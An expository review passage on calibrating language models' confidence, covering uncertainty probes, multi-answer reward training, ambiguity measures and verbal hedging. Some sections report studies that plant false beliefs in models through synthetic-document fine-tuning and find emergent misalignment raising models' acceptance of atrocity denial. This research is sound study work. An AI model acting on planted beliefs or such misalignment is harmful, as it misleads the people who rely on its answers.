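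The study then identified directions in the model's internal activity (patterns across many numbers) that vary with uncertainty, and altered the activity along them. The model's confidence reports changed, while the accuracy of its answers stayed largely the same. This shows that the model uses information about uncertainty when reporting confidence, whereas a probe alone can only show that the information is present. Confidence and answers are also partly separate, so a change in reported confidence need not reflect a change in the model's knowledge.

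All three studies support the idea that models can use information about their own uncertainty. Ackerman's finding that decisions follow entropy more closely than correctness fits with Yax and colleagues' result. The studies differ mainly in what they count as success. The ICML study compares confidence with the model's uncertainty, so a model that is 95% committed to a wrong year does well if it reports high confidence. Yax and colleagues trained their models to predict accuracy, and by that standard the same report does very badly. A model can therefore be trained to report honestly what it would answer, but that report describes the model and can be badly wrong about the battle.

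Studies of introspection and calibration also differ in how they treat knowledge of which subjects are difficult. Ackerman removes its influence statistically, because an outsider could have the same knowledge and it is therefore weak evidence of introspection. There is no reason to remove it for calibration, since a reader who wants to know whether a date is right doesn't care whether the model's doubt comes from introspection or from a poor record on medieval battles.

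If a model's confidence mostly follows how consistent its answers are, it can't be better than the process that makes them consistent. That process is ordinary training on text, which researchers have studied by planting claims in the training data.

### Repetition and reliable sources

Repeating a claim is the most obvious way to make a model hold it, but the variety of the documents seems to matter too. Slocum and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kang and Choi as evidence that when claims conflict, models favor the one that appears more often in training. They also found that a model applied a false claim more widely after training on many different kinds of document that supported it than after training on paraphrases of a single description. A wrong date repeated in textbooks, news articles and quizzes would have that kind of variety.

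Ideally, a model would also learn which sources deserve trust. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that this can happen in an artificial setting. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless code names and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two rounds:

1. The model saw definitions, such as one stating that "xyz" is Cleopatra, along with separate questions and answers about the same code names. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which acted as labels for two sources. Definitions from one source always agreed with the answers. Definitions from the other never did.
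2. The model then saw definitions of new code names from both sources, this time with no questions or answers to check them against.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new code names better when the definition had come from the reliable source. Nothing in the second round rewarded this difference. The first round had changed how the model learned from later text. The effect was small, but it also appeared in several other models and was stronger in larger ones.

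The researchers then made the labels less reliable. When each source was right half the time, the label made no difference, and the model absorbed the definitions that agreed with the answers. When the good source was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed its false definitions more than the bad source's true ones, even though the answers contradicted the false definitions. This is reasonable up to a point, since a source with a good record deserves some trust, but a model could also absorb an error from a normally reliable encyclopedia despite evidence against it elsewhere in the training text.

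When the researchers asked the model directly who a code name stood for, it did better with definitions from a source it had never seen before than with those from the reliable source. They couldn't explain this result, and they had no firm explanation for the main effect either. They did find that training on a definition and training on the matching answers changed the model's parameters in more similar directions when the source was reliable, which could be part of the mechanism.

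Slocum and colleagues found no benefit from naming famous institutions in their documents, which seems to conflict with these results. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave each source a record that the model could learn, because the source's definitions either agreed or disagreed with thousands of answers. The institutions named in the documents about cake temperatures had no such record. A model might learn to trust sources whose labels predict the rest of its training text, but that trust would still be based on agreement with text. If most of the text repeats a wrong date, the sources that repeat it will look reliable.

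Calibration depends on whether sources affect how firmly a model holds a claim, as well as which claim it adopts. Researchers could test this directly by training a model on documents about invented people, with 70% of the documents about each person giving one birth year and 30% another, and then asking for its confidence. Varying the reliability of the sources separately would show whether the model's confidence depends on the evidence or only on the number of documents.

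### How deeply a model holds a planted claim

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways to make a model treat a false claim as true: training it on synthetic documents, stating the claim in the prompt, and editing the model's parameters directly. The last two take less compute. Their 24 false claims ranged from conceivable recent events, such as a golfer turning down a contract, to obvious absurdities.

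Direct editing often changed one consequence of a claim without changing the others. Prompting worked well at first, but models tended to abandon the claim under pressure, and their internal activity distinguished it from real knowledge even before then. Training on synthetic documents usually had a much deeper effect. Telling the trained models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles reduced their belief in the planted claims only slightly. Giving a reasoning model more time to think didn't remove the claims either.

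This is a problem for any confidence score that depends on a model's internal state. If a plausible false claim behaves like genuine knowledge and has a similar internal representation, that state provides little basis for giving the claim lower confidence. More reasoning helps only if the model has learned something that conflicts with the claim, which is unlikely for the year of an obscure battle.

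A model need not have a single level of belief in a claim, even an absurd one. One model, trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity, used the law to solve physics problems but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A single confidence level, such as 80%, would not describe its behaviour in either case.

The experiments don't measure confidence directly. A second model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous responses. If a trained model had said that cakes probably bake at 450 °F but possibly at 350 °F, its answer might have been discarded. A belief rate of 80% across many questions is therefore not the same as 80% confidence in a claim.

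### Playing a role

A model can also assert a false claim because it is playing a character. This matters for confidence training, which might change how the assistant talks without changing how the model represents the claim. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether adopting a historical character changes a model's internal signals of truth. It used 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, and claims that people of the time believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through a substance called the aether.

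The researchers trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. They scaled the probe scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also had each model assert a claim, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether it still asserted the claim. The table gives results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model after three kinds of training.

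| Training | Rise in the truth score of false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Training on 300 answers made the model identify itself as the character 98% of the time but barely changed the truth scores. Prompting had a similarly shallow effect. The model often took back a false claim while still speaking as the character. It also abandoned some true claims, defending only 64.9% of those the character would have accepted, so backing down under pressure doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim.

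Deeper character training also taught the model to describe itself as the character and to prefer answers that fit the character's outlook. It moved the truth scores further, by 0.12 in the table and by 0.20 on a related measure later in the network. The trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did. With enough training of this kind, playing a character begins to change what the model treats as true.

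The last row covers emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly much more widely. It involves no historical character. The truth score rose most for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse those who committed them. These claims differ from those in the other rows, so the comparison is rough. Still, training on one subject can change how a model represents claims in another, so a developer who trains a model's confidence on trivia should also check its confidence in historical claims.

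Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than to whether the model treats it as true. The outdated claims already scored about 0.38 before the 300-answer training, well above ordinary falsehoods, perhaps because old books assert them. The scores did predict behaviour to some extent. Models defended about 7% of claims scoring one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those scoring one above it.

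*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports much larger shifts from role-play alone. In one experiment, a model argued both sides of whether it was conscious, and the internal signals that normally separate factual statements from false ones flipped back and forth as it changed sides. The paper attributes this to role-play, not to a change in the model's underlying knowledge. Both studies therefore treat role-play as shallow, but their results differ on whether it changes the internal signals. The subject may explain some of the difference, since there is much less settled text for a model to draw on about its own consciousness than about the aether. If the signals can flip within one conversation, a probe that is well calibrated on single questions could give misleading confidence scores after a long argument.

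## Training for questions with more than one defensible answer

Most calibration training compares each answer with a single correct one, so a model gets no credit for mentioning that people commemorate the end of the Second World War on different dates. Before training a model on questions with several defensible answers, developers have to decide what a good reply would contain.

When the evidence is disputed, it is sensible to train a model to give a probability for each answer, such as 60% that Genghis Khan was born in 1162 and 20% that he was born in 1155. At most one of these years is right, and the percentages show the reader how the evidence divides. If the question is ambiguous, such percentages would look like doubt about what happened. It is better to train the model to give each answer with the interpretation of the question that makes it correct, because the model can then be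 nearly certain of all of them.

The model could also ask the user what they mean. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trains a model to choose between answering and asking when it isn't clear what a user is referring to. The model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and pays a fixed cost $\lambda$ for each question it asks. If its chance of being right is $p$ now and would be $p'$ after the user's reply, the expected gain from asking is:

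$$(2p' - 1 - \lambda) - (2p - 1) = 2(p' - p) - \lambda$$

In the invented example about the end of the war, learning that the user meant the signing raised the model's confidence $p$ from 0.59 to 0.98. Asking would therefore raise the expected score if the penalty for asking were below about 0.78 points. The user's reply can't raise $p$ for Genghis Khan's birth year, or for a well-documented date that the model never learned, so asking only loses points in those cases.

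### Training a model to give several answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR, which rewards a correct answer and a calibrated confidence together, to several answers at once. Their model, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, reasons about the candidates and then writes exactly $K$ different answers, each with its own confidence. $K$ was three in the main experiments. The reward is:

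$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - c_i)^2$$

$q_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if that answer is on the list of correct ones and 0 if it isn't. With one answer, this is the RLCR reward. A reply earns nothing if it repeats an answer. On questions with only one correct answer, a reply loses a separate formatting reward if its confidences add up to more than 100%.

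If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $p$ as its confidence, the answer adds $p - p(1-p)/K$ to the expected reward. This amount rises with $p$, so the best policy is to name the $K$ most probable answers and state their true probabilities.

The researchers tested the method on three tasks:

- In the medical task, the model read a patient's symptoms and history and named three possible diagnoses. The key lists every condition that is plausible given that information, so several can count as correct.
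- The trivia task used HotpotQA questions with one or both of the necessary paragraphs removed. Each question still had one correct answer, but the model often lacked the information to find it.
- In the coding task, the model wrote three different programs for the same simple job.

For a patient who was coughing up blood and had chest pain and a fever, the trained model assigned 45% to pulmonary embolism, 35% to pneumonia and 20% to tuberculosis. The answer key listed nine diagnoses, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism, so the reward was 2 − (0.45² + 0.65² + 0.80²)/3, or about 1.58. A model trained only to give one correct answer answered tuberculosis with 95% confidence.

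The table compares ordinary RLCR with the version that gives several answers. The researchers ran the ordinary model three times to get three answers.

| Task | Training | Correct answers per set | First answer right | ECE of first answer | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| Medical | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
| Trivia | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
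| Trivia | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
| Coding | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
| Coding | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

The new training found more correct answers on every task and used less than half as many tokens. Prompting was a poor substitute on the medical task, where the ordinary RLCR model found only 0.49 correct answers per set when told to write three diagnoses in one reply. (The paper describes "correct answers per set" as a count but also gives a formula that divides it by three, so comparisons within a task are safer than the absolute values.) But the new training made the model's first diagnosis less accurate, which matters to a user who reads only that one.

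Some of the variety in the coding task is superficial. The researchers count two programs as different if their structure differs at all, and two of the three programs in their example make the same comparison and differ only in which intermediate values they store. A version of the task for historical questions would need a stricter rule, or it might count "2 September 1945" and "the day Japan signed the surrender" as two answers.

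Calibration got worse on the trivia task, where the ECE of the first answer rose from 0.13 to 0.31. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, so calibrated confidences would usually have added up to much less. Training didn't correct this, probably because the model rarely produced lower confidences. Single confidences can stay on a few high values for the same reason.

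None of the three tasks closely resembles disputed history. In the trivia task, the answer is well documented, and the model is uncertain only because it isn't given the document. In the coding task, several programs are correct and don't conflict. The medical task looks closer because the information supports several diagnoses, but its answer key lists the plausible diagnoses rather than the illness the patient had, so a confidence of 45% means a 45% chance that the diagnosis is on the list. If a history key accepted 1155, 1162 and 1167 in the same way, the reward would train the model to state nearly 100% confidence in each year, even though at least two of them must be wrong.

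### Why the usual measures fail on ambiguous questions

A model that offers several dates should also be able to identify why, but the usual measures of confidence are poor at distinguishing the reasons. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 measures on five models, including GPT-4.1 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, the first question has one right answer, the second asks for any one of several right answers, and the third lacks a detail needed to answer it.

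The table shows how well four of the measures identified bad replies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the third question, the only good reply was to ask for clarification.

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |
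| Semantic density, which combines the two | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 measures did worse on questions without a single right answer, but for opposite reasons. When several answers are right, the measures make a model look too uncertain. For example, one question asked for either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A model that knows both and names each half the time is never wrong, but its answers match only half the time. With $N$ equally good answers, each gets a probability of only $1/N$.

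Ambiguous questions make a model look too certain. The models in the study almost never asked for clarification and usually chose one reading and answered it, often consistently, so the measures showed little uncertainty. These questions are more extreme than the one about the end of the war, which has a conventional answer. The study also left out reasoning models, which may notice missing details more often.

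Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, proved that no measure based only on a model's answer probabilities can reliably separate ignorance from a real spread of correct answers. They split the model's total uncertainty into two parts:

$$\text{total} = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

Here $p$ is the model's distribution over answers and $p^*$ is the true one. The entropy $H(p^*)$ measures how spread out the correct answers are. The second term measures how far $p$ is from $p^*$, and is zero when they match. Suppose a model gives two dates 50% each. If half the people asking want one date and half want the other, the second term is zero and the model has nothing to learn. If only one date is right, the second term is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so no calculation on those probabilities alone can distinguish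 them.

The researchers also tested existing measures on questions with several correct answers and found that they did little better than chance. To get $p^*$, they counted how often each answer appears in text together with the relevant facts. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gave 67% and 33%. Both names are correct, so a model that split its probability evenly between them would seem slightly ignorant only because people write about Elsa more often. For a disputed birth year, the same method would treat how often a year is repeated as evidence that it is correct.

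More information has to come from somewhere other than the answers, such as the question itself. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) had a model write several clarified versions of a question, grouped those with the same meaning, and estimated how likely each meaning was. They used the entropy of those estimates as the ambiguity score, without having the model answer the question. Estimating the probability of each meaning is close to estimating $P(r \mid q)$ in the sum over readings for the question about the end of the war.

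Averaged over three sets of questions, the best version of the new method detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that compares answers. Both results are fairly weak, though the new method needed far fewer tokens. It has a stronger advantage in separating ambiguity from ignorance. With the older methods, the ambiguity score sometimes had a correlation of about 0.5 with the ignorance score. The new score significantly reduced that correlation in 62% of comparisons and never significantly increased it.

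Two interpretations of a question can also have the same answer. Someone who asks when the war ended may be thinking of Britain's commemoration or Japan's, and 15 August is right for both. A method that compares interpretations would classify the question as ambiguous. If the user only wants a date, it is more useful to compare the answers, which would show no ambiguity.

Another test is to clarify the question and check whether the model's uncertainty falls. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* reports that clarification greatly reduced uncertainty on questions labelled ambiguous but had little effect where the model lacked knowledge. This test would not distinguish a lack of knowledge from disputed evidence, because clarifying the question resolves neither.

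### When people disagree about the right answer

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argued that a model can describe human disagreement perfectly and still look badly calibrated if the answer key records only the majority's choice. Suppose that on every question, 60 of 100 people choose A and 40 choose B. A model that answers A with 60% confidence matches this split exactly. But the key lists A every time, so the model is marked right every time and appears underconfident by 40 points. It would have to report 100% confidence to get an ECE of zero.

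They demonstrated this on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with 100 votes on each question. A hypothetical model whose probabilities always matched the split of the votes had an accuracy of 100% and an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, which was much less accurate, had an ECE of 0.14. A standard adjustment called temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but reduced the average difference between its probabilities and the split of the votes only from 0.26 to 0.22.

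The score isn't faulty, but the objection is right about what such a score means. Someone who knows that 60% of people choose A can be certain that the majority chooses A. A majority key tests only whether a model can predict the majority's answer, not what share of people would give it. A model that is 100% confident of 2 September because its key always gives that date is likewise predicting the key.

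Baan and colleagues proposed comparing the model's probabilities with the full spread of human votes. Their main measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, so a model that says 70% and 30% when the votes split 60% to 40% has an error of 0.10. The measure needs many votes per question, because with a single vote it becomes one minus the probability the model gave to that vote, and a model does best on average by putting 100% on the most popular answer. The Brier score avoids this problem. If the key for each question is one person's vote chosen at random, a model gets the best expected Brier score by stating the true split.

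For ambiguous questions, the share of people who choose each interpretation is a good target for a model's confidence, because the uncertainty is about what people mean. Developers could ask a few hundred people what they mean by "the end of the war". Matching people's answers works less well when the evidence is disputed. Suppose every historian thinks 1162 is 60% likely to be Genghis Khan's birth year. If each had to name one year, all of them would name 1162, and a model trained on their votes would learn to state 100% confidence. Asking each historian for probabilities and averaging them would give 60%, though historians who rely on the same few chronicles could still share the same mistake.

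Another way to answer Baan's objection is to label each answer with the convention that makes it correct. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to do something close to this. In one example, a passage about the history of Silesia is followed by the question "What other state ruled it?" The reply lists Greater Moravia as the ruler before Bohemia, the early Polish state as the ruler after Bohemia, and the Holy Roman Empire as the ruler in the 14th century. The reward for ambiguous questions is the share of answers in the answer key that the model finds, while for clear questions it is the share of the model's answers that are correct, which discourages invented readings.

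Saparina and Lapata report that the model found more of the valid answers than the methods they compared it with, and that human judges considered its readings meaningful. This kind of reward would also penalise a reply that calls the invention of the radio disputed but leaves out Popov, as many replies did in the audit of contested inventions. But it checks only the answers, so a correct date paired with the wrong reading would earn the full reward. It also doesn't penalise extra wrong answers to ambiguous questions. The model's answers also don't include confidence levels.

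Collecting several valid answers for each question takes a lot of work. In *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) automated it by having models attempt each question many times and checking any alternative answers against evidence. That would probably work for the end of the war, because documents support each date. For Genghis Khan, the same check would find evidence for all three years but couldn't show which was right.

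Labels of this kind don't settle a real dispute. "1155, according to Rashid al-Din" correctly reports what a chronicle says about Genghis Khan's birth, and a model can be very confident of that, but the reader still doesn't know when he was born.

Developers could instead score only the claims that someone can check. For a question about Genghis Khan's birth year, they would score whether the reply correctly reports which source supports which year, but not its confidence in the year. This avoids training on an invented correct answer. But the model could learn to favor safe statements such as "historians disagree", and its confidence in the birth year would depend on what it had learned from other dates. Because calibration has often carried over poorly to unfamiliar questions, this method would work better alongside expert probabilities than in place of them.

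### A small training set for disputed dates

Each label in the hypothetical training set below lists the reasonable readings of a question, a weight for how often people mean each one, and the expert probability of each answer under that reading. The historical dates are real, but the weights and probabilities are invented.

| Question | Kind of uncertainty | Label |
|---|---|---|
| When did the Second World War end? | Ambiguity | Signing (60%): 2 September 1945. Announcement (25%): 14 August 1945 in Washington, 15 August in Tokyo. Europe (10%): 8 May 1945, or 9 May by Moscow time. Legal end for the United States (5%): 28 April 1952. |
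| In what year was Genghis Khan born? | Disputed evidence | One reading. 1162: 60%. 1155: 20%. 1167: 15%. Another year: 5%. |
| When did the San Francisco peace treaty come into force for Guatemala? | Ignorance | One reading. 23 September 1954: 100%. |

The model lists its dates, gives a confidence for each and names a reading where the question needs one. Its reward is:

$$R = \sum_r w_r \sum_a \left(2\,c_{ra}\,q_{ra} - q_{ra}^2\right) - 0.05\,u$$

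Here $w_r$ is the share of people who mean reading $r$, $q_{ra}$ is the model's confidence in date $a$ under that reading, and $c_{ra}$ is the probability the label gives that date. The number of readings that aren't on the label is $u$. A date without a reading counts as the model's answer under every reading, and a repeated date counts once. When a question has one reading and one right answer, the reward for a single date is the same as in RLCR. The term in brackets is largest when $q$ equals $c$, so reporting honest confidence still gives the highest reward.

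| Question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| End of the war | All four readings with the right dates, 99% each | 1.00 |
| End of the war | 2 September 1945, no reading, 59% | 0.36 |
| End of the war | 2 September 1945, no reading, 99% | 0.21 |
| Genghis Khan | 1162 at 65%, 1155 at 15%, 1167 at 15% | 0.42 |
| Genghis Khan | 1162 at 99% | 0.21 |
| Guatemala | The right date at 95% | 1.00 |
| Guatemala | "I don't know", or a wrong date at 1% | 0.00 |
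| Guatemala | A wrong date at 90% | −0.81 |

On the first question, lowering the confidence in a bare date from 99% to 59% raises the reward a little, but explaining the readings raises it much more. On the second, 0.42 is close to the highest possible reward, because nobody knows the year. This kind of training compares replies to the same question, so that limit doesn't put the second question at a disadvantage. The penalty for unlisted readings stops the model from presenting each chronicle as a separate reading of "born" and claiming 99% for all of them.

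On the third question, a model that doesn't know the day but says "within a few years of 1952" gets no credit, although the reader would find that answer useful. A fuller label would include partial credit for a correct period.

Researchers have tried most of the parts separately. Puri and colleagues trained a model to give several answers with confidences, and Saparina and Lapata trained one to pair answers with readings. *Rewarding Doubt* also gave each answer its own confidence when training on lists of answers. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to score an answer from 0 to 10 against one stated reading, which could help check that each date goes with the right reading. Goloburda and colleagues built sets of related questions that are a close model for the three-way design, but used them only for testing. Their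 second kind of question also has several correct answers, while a question with disputed evidence has at most one. None of these studies used historians' probabilities as a training target or combined all the parts in one reward.

A real training set would need many more questions. Puri and colleagues used 25,000 for the medical task, while Saparina and Lapata had only 741 ambiguous conversations, which they repeated until ambiguous conversations outnumbered clear ones by three to one. There probably aren't thousands of well-studied historical disputes with expert probabilities, so disputed evidence would be the hardest part to collect. The set would also need plenty of settled dates, or the model might learn to offer alternatives for everything. Developers would then have to test the model on disputes absent from its training data, because it could do well on these three questions by memorising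 their labels.

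## Confidence put into words, and what readers make of it

Chatbots usually express confidence with phrases like "probably" or "I think", and rarely with a number like 0.7. These phrases fit into a paragraph better than percentages do, but the model may choose one that doesn't match its confidence, and the reader may take it to mean more or less confidence than the model has.

### Accurate words and faithful words

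Researchers call a hedge factually calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, and faithfully calibrated if it matches the model's internal confidence. They usually estimate internal confidence from how consistent the model's answers are when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

In an invented example, someone asks a model 20 times for the year of a minor battle. It answers 1386 in 19 replies and 1388 in the other, so its internal confidence in 1386 is 95%. But it is right on only 60% of similar questions. "Almost certainly 1386" would be faithful to its internal confidence but would overstate its accuracy, which "probably 1386" would match. If the model said "probably" about every such battle, its wording would match its accuracy on average, but readers couldn't tell which years it always repeats and which it keeps changing.

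*MetaFaith* (2025) reports that leading methods for matching confidence to accuracy mostly made models' wording less faithful to their own confidence. Even faithful wording, like any confidence based on how consistent a model's outputs are, doesn't warn readers of an error the model has firmly learned.

### Whether "probably" means the same thing twice

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still be informative, as long as it always used the word for the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each phrase $E$, they averaged the model's internal confidence over the $S$ sentences that contained it:

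$$\text{MIC}_E = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \,\ni\, E} \text{conf}(s)$$

MIC stands for marker internal confidence. To get $\text{conf}(s)$, the researchers had the model answer the same question several more times and took the share of replies that didn't contradict sentence $s$. They kept phrases that appeared at least ten times and treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

The table shows five of the models. The errors are average gaps between a phrase's MIC and the model's confidence in new sentences containing that phrase. Ranking agreement measures how similar the order of the phrases, from least to most confident, is between tasks. A value of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means there is no relation.

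| Model | Error on the same task | Error on other tasks | Ranking agreement | Ranking agreement without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

A phrase's meaning changes between tasks, so a reader who has learned what "likely" means in a model's trivia answers could misjudge it in science answers. For most models, much of the apparent stability in the order of the phrases across tasks comes from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, agreement between tasks on that order fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for the largest Qwen model.

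The phrases' MICs are also close together. Within a task, their standard deviation was between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model. If the mean were 0.80 and the figure 20%, most phrases would have MICs between 0.64 and 0.96. Larger models used phrases more consistently but separated them less. The smaller separation may partly explain the consistency, because a model whose phrases all mean about 0.9 is easy to predict on a new task.

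For several models, a phrase's MIC rose and fell with accuracy on the task, with correlations above 0.6. "Probably" therefore tends to go with lower internal confidence on hard questions than on easy ones. Liu and Cohan find this somewhat hopeful, since a model that can detect difficulty might be able to satisfy both standards at once. Prompting was less encouraging, because telling four of the models that they had good insight into their own confidence moved the phrases' MICs even closer together.

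Models seem to have the vocabulary to express confidence. Steyvers and Peters cite research in which recent models, asked to translate such phrases into probabilities, matched the average human reading fairly well. Models have trouble choosing a phrase for their own claims.

### Training a model to choose its words

In an early attempt at Google, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, taught Gemini 1.0 models to add phrases that match accuracy. They built the training examples in four steps:

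1. The model answered a question, and its P(True) for that answer served as its confidence.
2. The researchers corrected these numbers using a small set of questions with known answers, by fitting a curve from confidence to accuracy that never falls.
3. They converted each corrected number into a phrase, using a survey of the probabilities people associate with such phrases.
4. They attached the phrase to the answer and trained the model on the result.

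The trained models' phrases were well calibrated on new questions from two sets. Placing the phrase after the answer worked better than placing it before or inside it, perhaps because the model could take the finished answer into account. The researchers scored the phrases by turning them back into numbers with the same survey table. The test therefore shows that the model learned the table, but not how readers would interpret its replies.

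The method failed on a third set, TruthfulQA, made up of questions that people often answer with a misconception. The models' judgements of their own answers were poorly calibrated, and the correction didn't improve them enough for the researchers to use them in training. The correction used only 100 questions, compared with 2,000 for trivia, but the failure still matters because readers most need a warning about misconceptions.

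In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly tried to make a model's wording match its internal confidence. In their method, RLMF, the model writes a confidence number after every sentence. It also produces 32 replies to each question, and its internal confidence is measured by how much they agree. Most of the reward is for numbers that match that confidence, and smaller parts are for correct answers, factual calibration and the right format.

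The new element is a second judgement. The model also predicts what share of its confidence numbers will fall within 0.10 of its internal confidence. The training compares this prediction with the actual share:

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

If a reply's confidence numbers match better than average for its group, training multiplies that part of its learning signal by $1 + Z$. If three of a reply's four numbers match, the actual share is 0.75. A prediction of 0.75 makes $Z$ equal to 1 and doubles the signal. A poor prediction of 0.25 makes $Z$ equal to 0.75, which still multiplies the signal by 1.75.

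Once the numbers are faithful, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the reply with suitable phrases. The developer can change the style for doctors or schoolchildren without retraining the first model. The table gives averages over ten sets of questions. The first column of figures measures faithfulness, where 1 is perfect, and the last gives the Brier score of the model's internal confidence, where lower is better.

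| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| RLMF, rewritten in words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| RLMF, rewritten in words | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
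| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |

These are large gains for small models, and training on one set of questions also produced gains on nine others, including mathematics. Training on any of three other sets gave similar results, between 0.80 and 0.81. The paper's headline improvement of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from Qwen, where ordinary training had slightly reduced faithfulness. For Llama, the improvement was about 9%.

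It's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the model's judgement of itself, because the multiplier gives extra weight to nearly all the better replies, whether the model's prediction is good or bad, and ordinary training doesn't. The choice of questions also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions, half where the model thought its wording had best matched its confidence and half where it thought the match was worst. With randomly chosen questions instead, Qwen's accuracy was 23%.

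Brier scores measure how well confidence predicts correctness, which faithfulness does not. After RLMF, Llama's internal confidence scored 0.26, worse than the score of about 0.24 it would get by assigning 41% confidence to every answer. Its wording had become a good guide to how consistently it answers, but still didn't reliably indicate whether it is right. Qwen's internal confidence scored 0.19, compared with about 0.25 for assigning the same confidence to every answer, so it did carry information about whether Qwen's answers were right.

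Liu and colleagues treat the tension between the two standards as inherent and let the model's users decide which to prioritize. For historical dates, accuracy should come first. Their experiments cover only English questions and models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

A hedge that passes both tests can still mislead if readers take "probably" to mean 80% when the model uses it for claims that are right 65% of the time. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can then make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

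The definition suits long replies, where a paragraph may contain a dozen claims with different degrees of doubt. It also makes calibration depend on the reader, so a text could be calibrated for historians but not for schoolchildren.

Band and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in two stages. First the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model summarised them, turning the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% another, the summary would say so. The Llama model then learned to write such summaries directly. In the second stage, it wrote a paragraph $z$, and a simulated reader used the paragraph to give probabilities for the answers to a related question $x$. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer $y$:

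$$R = \ln f(x, z)_y$$

The logarithmic score doesn't encourage deliberate nonsense here, as it does when developers combine it with a point for correctness. A paragraph of nonsense leaves the right answer with almost no probability, which is the worst result the model can get. The model also earns more reward for naming several plausible answers than for committing to one.

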